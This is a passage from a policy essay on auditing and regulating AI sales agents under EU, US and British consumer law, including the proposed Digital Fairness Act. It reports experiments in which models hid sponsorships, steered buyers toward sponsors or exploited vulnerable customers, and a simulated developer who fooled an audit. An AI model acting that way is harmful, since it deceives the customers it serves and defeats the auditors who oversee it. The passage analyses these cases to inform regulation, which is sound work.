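A company that knows about an audit could also doctor the evidence. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers an auditor's question with the model's response to a different one. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching this, although they again used small models. Unannounced test buyers are a simpler defence, since a company can't doctor its replies to auditors it hasn't identified.

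However, unannounced testing may break the company's terms of service, which often forbid automated access or false accounts. An outside researcher risks losing access or facing a legal threat. These terms pose less risk to a regulator using its own legal powers.

### Who can make a company hand over its records

Investigators without legal power to demand access get only what the company offers. Goyal and colleagues describe the aftermath of a break-in by autonomous OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

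Courts and regulators can demand more, as the Federal Trade Commission's use of Amazon's internal memos showed. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further by giving outside researchers a right to data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that from January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service, including its advertising system, undergo independent audits and publish a repository of its ads.

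The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two ways for researchers to get data. Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit organisations, can request data that is publicly accessible on the service. Researchers at research institutions can also apply for non-public data, which could include when an agent made its offers. They apply through a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the company is established decides whether to demand the data. For OpenAI, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The decision should normally take no more than 80 working days.

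The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU. These risks include harm to "a high level of consumer protection", so research on headphone purchases could qualify. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request, but commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing it.

Regulators have a separate power to require a company to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithmic systems, according to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. A regulator could use this power to examine an agent's training objective, for example by asking whether the developers counted returns against a sale during training.

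These rights are new and have not yet produced much. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that by 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data, mostly about social media, and were still assessing them. Researchers have been able to request public data for longer, but access is unreliable. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and data that differ from what ordinary users see.

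It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The Commission designated it as a search engine, but Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that users can chat with it without searching the web. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but nobody has settled this. A customer who describes a bad day and then accepts an offer may never have triggered a search.

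Even a successful request to OpenAI might give researchers only half the evidence. OpenAI would have records of what the customer wrote and when the ad appeared, but the shop would have the record of whether she returned the headphones. The DSA would give researchers a right to the shop's records only if the shop were also a very large platform, as AliExpress is. Most shops are not, so researchers would need their cooperation to learn whether customers regretted what they bought.

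## What rules could govern agents that sell

An auditor who proves that an agent presses harder on upset customers must still identify a rule that the company broke. Legislators wrote most of the rules that might apply with advertisements, websites and human salespeople in mind. Two recent exceptions are the European Union's AI Act, which bans some manipulative AI systems, and the Digital Fairness Act that the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, which includes rules for software that buys things on people's behalf.

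### European law now in force

The broadest law is the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each of the 27 member states implements through its own national law. It bans sellers from misleading people and from aggressive practices such as harassment and undue influence. A seller may be acting aggressively by knowingly exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair a customer's judgement. Bereavement can be grave enough, as when an undertaker sells a grieving widower a coffin he can't afford, but an argument with a manager probably isn't.

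Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. That describes much of what a selling agent might do. But the article exempts practices already covered by the 2005 directive or data protection law. It also applies only to platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, so it excludes shops that sell only their own goods. It may also exclude ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine.

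The AI Act carries the heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if three further things are true:

1. The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
2. They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
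3. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban in the same article covers systems that exploit the age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" of a person or group. This ban, too, applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm.

Few shopping cases would meet the harm requirement. Someone who regrets buying $300 headphones has lost money, but most people would not call that significant harm. The ban on manipulative techniques also covers harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that 50,000 small losses add up to significant harm. That argument is harder to make under the ban on exploiting vulnerability, which requires significant harm to an individual person. Being upset or excited is also not one of the vulnerabilities listed in that ban. The payday-loan tests come much closer to falling under it, because a person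 who can't pay the rent is in a difficult economic situation and an expensive loan could do them serious damage.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques does not require a company to intend the harm, so it could cover an agent that learned from sales data to make its offers late at night. But the ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and the company could argue that the agent's manipulation was not purposeful. The Act's preamble also states that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative.

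The law firm Goodwin notes that chatbots have few obligations under the AI Act unless they are explicitly manipulative, and that emotion recognition remains legal, although the Act treats it as high-risk. Even the high-risk rules would not cover most shopping agents, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An agent that infers emotion from a typed complaint about a manager falls outside that definition.

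### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposal would repeal the 2005 directive and put most of its content into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Commission says it wants to replace 27 sets of national rules with one. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) considers enforcement the more important reason, because the Commission can enforce rules itself only if they apply directly.

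Article 10 reuses much of the wording of the Digital Services Act's rule on interfaces but applies it to every trader with an online interface. A shop's chat window would presumably count as one. The article would ban designs "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The second part of the ban matters most for timed offers, because a company can distort behaviour without making a false statement.

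An annex lists 62 practices that are always unfair, ten of them dark patterns, according to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The dark patterns include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) had reported the same number of dark patterns two days before publication. The list also includes false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups, and the European Commission could add to it without a new law. An agent can do most of these things in words, although a judge would have to decide whether an agent that repeats an offer is "nagging" in the same sense as a pop-up.

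The rules on personalisation are narrower. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers, but only if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is in one of those groups.

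The Commission's own impact assessment preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. That ban would have come closest to dealing with the exploitation of impulse. Under the current text, an advertising system that used somebody's depression would be using health data, but one that used the quarrel with the manager would not.

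The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, had instead wanted the law to state that a company breaches its duty of professional diligence when it exploits "digital vulnerability". The proposed Digital Fairness Act does redefine vulnerability, and *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes its recognition that personal circumstances can make anybody vulnerable. But the circumstance must still be grave enough to impair judgement, so an ordinary bad evening probably won't qualify.

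In large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. National authorities in such cases must be able to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion worldwide and €5 billion in those countries, the Commission's maximum would be €3 billion, while a national maximum could be as low as €200 million. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) adds that non-EU companies would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU.

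None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to take positions and can change any of it. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a timetable under which they are expected to fully bind companies by 2030 at the latest.

### Agents that make contracts for their users

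Articles 26 and 27 cover "automated systems", meaning software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as entering a contract, without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that this includes both a retailer's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. A program that reorders washing powder by fixed rules could also count.

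The first time people use such a system, they would have to choose how much it may do alone. They could confirm every contract, only some, or none. They could set the criteria themselves, such as a maximum price. An agent that asks for confirmation must first give the essential information, including the price and who the seller is.

Article 26(4)(b) adds an exception for conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider gets any payment for proposing a contract, or has some other conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the user has chosen. For example, if the provider were paid for proposing a $12 bag of coffee, the agent would have to disclose the payment and ask the user to confirm the purchase.

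| What the user chose | Nobody pays the provider | The shop pays the provider a commission |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | The agent asks | The agent discloses the commission and asks |
| Confirm only above $20 | The agent buys | The agent discloses the commission and asks |
| Confirm nothing | The agent buys | The agent discloses the commission and asks |

This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid commissions, because an agent that keeps interrupting is less useful. Dolejš reports that the law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, sees the disclosure rule as a way to keep agents from becoming "double agents".

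This protection depends on how well the confirmation works, and in Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment, people made just as many mistakes when they had to confirm their choice. A disclosed commission gives buyers new information, unlike a plain "Confirm?", but labels have also had weak effects. Article 26 also leaves out financial services, so it would not cover a payday loan. A chatbot that only recommends a product and sends the user to a shop's website makes no contract, so it would probably fall under the general ban on manipulative interfaces instead.

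Users could change their settings at any time, which is a problem for impulse purchases in particular. The man who limited his clothes budget on Sunday could remove the limit at 11:40 on Friday night. British gambling regulators have dealt with a similar problem by requiring online betting sites to lower a customer's deposit limit immediately on request but wait 24 hours before raising it. The Digital Fairness Act could use the same rule without taking any choice away for longer than a day.

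### Objections to the proposal

Eighteen months before the Commission published its text, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an association of technology companies, argued in its *Digital Fairness Act* paper that a new law would merely duplicate existing ones. It reasoned that EU consumer law already applies to every business that deals with consumers, and relies on broad principles so that legislators don't have to rewrite it for each new technology. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) similarly counts five existing laws that partly cover the practices concerned.

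Germany's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV) argues in *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that better enforcement can't make up for unclear rules. Its example is the Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns, which exempts practices that other laws cover, so nobody can say with confidence how far the ban reaches. The argument is good for dark patterns in general but weaker for false deadlines and pre-ticked boxes, where the existing rules are fairly clear and regulators have won cases with them.

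Digital rights campaigners have the opposite complaint. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the new bans on manipulative design but objects that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. The rules on agents do leave much to users, who have to pick a level of autonomy, set criteria and then read each confirmation. A defender of the proposal could answer that only users know how much they want to delegate. But I find the campaigners' objection persuasive for conflicts of interest, because a user can't judge from a one-line disclosure how much a commission has affected the agent's choice.

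Busch praises a rule under which a free trial would become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly agreed at the end, but would have liked it to cover trials that cost a token amount, since a company could otherwise avoid the rule by charging €1. Sibony and colleagues think the Commission should be able to update the whole list of banned practices, not just the digital ones. This broader power would make a legal challenge more likely, since critics already question how far the Commission should be able to extend bans without the Parliament and the Council.

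The Commission estimates that the package would save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or roughly €30 for each person in the EU. The figure includes the value of consumers' time and covers everything from ticket queues to subscriptions, so it isn't evidence about AI agents.

### Deception and unfairness in American law

The United States has no law on selling agents comparable to Articles 26 and 27, but the FTC Act's bans on deceptive and unfair practices could both apply. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated disguised advertising as deceptive. In the flight tests, most models hid sponsorships when they interrupted. A travel site whose assistant did this to real customers would risk violating the Act.

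A discount that appears at 11:30 p.m. is harder to call deceptive, since everything the agent says about it could be true. The FTC would probably have to call it unfair, which requires three things:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The first requirement is easier to meet than the AI Act's because the FTC counts a small harm to many people as substantial. For example, 50,000 regretted purchases of $30 each would be a $1.5 million injury. Proving that customers could not avoid the loss would be harder. The company would point out that they could have said no, and the FTC would answer that nobody can guard against a delay they don't know about. Some customers were glad of the discount, and their savings count in the company's favour.

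Regulators in New York have asked a more limited question about AI systems that recommend financial products: who pays for the recommendations? This is a sensible place to start because a regulator can establish from contracts and invoices that a lender pays a chatbot company, without proving that the chatbot's wording changed anyone's decision. In the investment-fund experiment, a chatbot told to promote the worse provider persuaded many people to choose it, so the answer could matter a great deal to customers. The same question would be useful in Europe, where Article 26 excludes financial products.

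### Britain's position on AI agents

Britain has no separate law for AI agents. When Meta launched Muse there, the Competition and Markets Authority's position was that ordinary consumer law applies. A shop could not defend a false statement by saying a model wrote it. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what its website chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares.

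British law descends from the same 2005 directive. Like the directive, it deals well with false claims and hidden prices but has no rule about a true offer timed for a weak moment. However, the British authority can already decide cases and impose fines, the kind of power the Commission is asking for.

### Five rules and three cases

Legislators who want to go further have several kinds of rule to choose from. Three invented cases help to compare them:

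- **Headphones.** A user clicks an ad and chats with an agent labelled "Sponsored". It praises the brand's $200 pair and gives each rival one dull, doubtful sentence.
- **The camera case.** A retailer's assistant helps a customer choose a camera. As she is about to pay, it suggests a $30 case.
- **The coffee club.** A buyer's agent orders the coffee its user asked for, and leaves a box ticked that adds a $9-a-month subscription.

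| Rule | Headphones | Camera case | Coffee club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label paid promotion | The label is already there | The customer knows it is a shop | No effect, as nobody paid the agent |
| Separate advice from promotion | Keeps the sponsor out of ordinary answers but not out of this chat | Hard to apply, since the shop does both | No effect |
| Duty of loyalty to the buyer | The agent works for the brand | The agent works for the shop | The agent must act for its user |
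| No promotion once the buyer has chosen | Applies only if the user had already picked a pair | Bans the suggestion | Bans the shop's pre-ticked box |
| Cooling-off period | The user can return the headphones | The customer can return the case | The user can cancel, if they notice |

Labels help least in these cases. They are cheap, though, and a company that has to label paid promotions must keep track of them, which gives regulators records to check. Labels could also disclose more, such as the agent's instructions. In the political chatbot experiment, people who saw the chatbot's actual instructions were much harder to persuade than those who only learned that they were talking to an AI.

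### Separating advice from promotion

Newspapers have traditionally kept the people who sell advertising away from the people who write reviews. A similar rule for chatbots would withhold information about who is paying from the model that answers questions. OpenAI says it already keeps ChatGPT's ads separate from its answers, and a law could make that voluntary separation mandatory.

A rule could bar information about sponsors from a shopping assistant's instructions. An auditor with access to the system could test compliance by switching sponsorship on and off and checking that the answers stay the same, which is much easier than deciding whether a particular sentence is manipulative. The rule would prevent the kind of steering that Wu and colleagues found, because the assistant's instructions could no longer list sponsoring airlines.

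This rule allows the headphone chat because it is openly promotional. European law on comparative advertising already forbids companies from denigrating competitors' products, and it requires comparisons to be objective and about verifiable features. An agent that invents a complaint about a rival's battery breaks that law, but one that describes the rival accurately but blandly in seven words probably doesn't. Downplaying rivals this way seemed to persuade readers more than praise did.

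Customers who ask a sponsored agent how two rival products compare deserve an answer. Requiring the agent to send such questions back to the unsponsored chatbot might therefore be a better rule than forbidding it to discuss rivals at all.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees owe a duty of loyalty, which means they must put the client's interests before their own. The proposed rule on commissions is a milder version of this duty, although Legal 500 describes it as the duty "written as a product specification". A trustee must normally avoid conflicts of interest, while an agent under Article 26 could have any number of conflicts if it disclosed them and asked each time.

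A duty of loyalty suits a buyer's agent well but the other two poorly. The shop's assistant works for the shop, and a law that required it to put the customer first would make its ordinary job illegal. Such a law might also lead people to trust a salesperson more than they should. A simpler rule would require every agent to state whom it works for and prohibit it from falsely claiming to be on the buyer's side.

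The coffee club example shows that loyalty isn't enough even for a buyer's agent. The agent had no reason to favour the shop but failed to untick a box, which in law is a matter of care rather than loyalty. The user needs the agent to have a duty to work as carefully as a competent person would, which might mean checking the basket for anything the user didn't request.

In this case the shop is also at fault. EU law already entitles customers to a refund of extra charges added through a pre-ticked box, and an agent that fails to untick the box has not expressly agreed to the charge, just as a person would not have. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission is concerned that automated purchases may go beyond what users consented to, which could lead to disputes over whether the contract is valid. Some shops might respond by refusing to deal with agents. A clear rule that extras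 require express consent would protect buyers and also protect honest shops from such disputes.

A loyal agent must also decide which of a buyer's wishes to serve. If it orders the jacket on Friday night, it does what the man wants then but breaks the rule he made on Sunday. A law could settle this by requiring agents to follow limits that users set in advance, and to impose a delay before users can loosen them.

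### Promotion after the buyer has chosen

A ban on promoting anything after the buyer has made a choice would directly address the interruptions in the flight tests. Like England's restrictions on checkout food, a regulator could enforce it without proving that anyone felt an urge or that the seller knew about it. An auditor would find the message in which the buyer chose, then look for unrequested offers after it.

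Such a ban could leave some customers worse off, as the camera case shows. Suppose 60 customers accept the suggestion. Most needed a case, and each of them saves $6 worth of time and trouble by not having to come back for one. The others regret buying it, and each loses $20 because the $30 case is worth only $10 to them. On these figures, the ban helps customers overall only if more than 13 of the 60 would regret the purchase.

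The assistant could keep most of the benefit by mentioning camera cases while the customer is still comparing models. The law could also allow warnings about anything the product needs to work, such as a battery that isn't included. Companies would try to describe everything as essential. They might also keep asking "Are you sure about that one?" so that the customer never finishes choosing. The rule would therefore need to treat the first clear choice as final unless the buyer reopens it.

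### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off periods began as a response to doorstep selling. A 1972 American rule gives people three business days to cancel many purchases made at home, but it doesn't cover sales made entirely online. A 1985 European directive gave customers at least seven days to cancel doorstep purchases. EU and British customers can already withdraw from most online purchases, including impulsive ones, within 14 days.

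This remedy suits the problem well because it lets the buyer reconsider later, and nobody has to establish why the seller chose that moment. But buyers often have to pay for return postage, and many won't bother to return a $30 camera case. The right usually excludes food that spoils quickly, so it doesn't help someone who orders a late-night cheesecake. The headphone buyer may also be happy with the $200 pair and never learn that a better one cost $140.

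A cooling-off period works worst when people don't know they have bought something. The user of the coffee agent might notice the subscription only after two or three payments, long after the 14 days have passed. Britain's new subscription rules will give customers a second cooling-off period when a free trial turns into a paid contract. This helps customers if they read the reminder.

The EU rule on free trials proposed under the Digital Fairness Act goes further by changing what happens when the customer does nothing. Customers who do nothing during a cooling-off period keep paying, whereas under this rule they would not be charged when a free trial ended unless they had agreed to continue. Since many people keep subscriptions only because they never get round to cancelling, this difference could matter more than the length of any cooling-off period. Legislators could extend the rule to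 all recurring purchases that an agent makes without an explicit instruction.

### The case for leaving things alone

There is a reasonable case for waiting to write new rules. No public study has shown an agent identifying when a buyer is vulnerable, and the products change every few months, so a rule written around today's chat windows could be out of date before 2030. Regulators have successfully applied old laws to new checkouts, and those laws also cover agents. Each new confirmation screen also makes the others less effective, because people who see dozens of them stop reading.

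Competition could help too. A customer who dislikes a shop's pushy assistant can go elsewhere, and an independent buyer's agent makes that easier by comparing many shops at once. But shops may try to keep such agents out. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, but a federal appeals court vacated it in August 2026. According to Legal 500, the court held that, on the evidence before it, the person accessing Amazon's systems was the user who directed the agent. If other courts agree, shops will find it harder to treat a customer's agent as an intruder, which may help buyers more than another label would.

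Informed users can protect themselves to some extent, since a single sentence was often enough to stop a model from favouring a sponsor. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a list of demands from Europe's consumer organisations, is much less hopeful. It argues that digital markets widen the gap in information and bargaining power between businesses and consumers, and it calls on lawmakers to update the idea of the "average consumer" that EU law relies on.

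Competition and user education both depend on people noticing what an agent does. Customers leave a shop that annoys them, but in the bookshop experiment fewer than a quarter noticed the openly persuasive chatbot's bias, and a well-timed discount is even harder to spot. Companies that exploit impulse could keep their customers and earn more than those that don't. The argument for waiting to regulate is much stronger for tactics that buyers can see, such as a clumsy upsell at payment, than for an offer held back until late at night.

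A government that prefers to wait before restricting any sales tactics could still require companies to record who paid for each recommendation and when the agent made it. Regulators could then find out whether agents are exploiting impulse. The cost would be modest for firms that already log these conversations, but storing more of what people tell a chatbot about their bad days would create a privacy risk.
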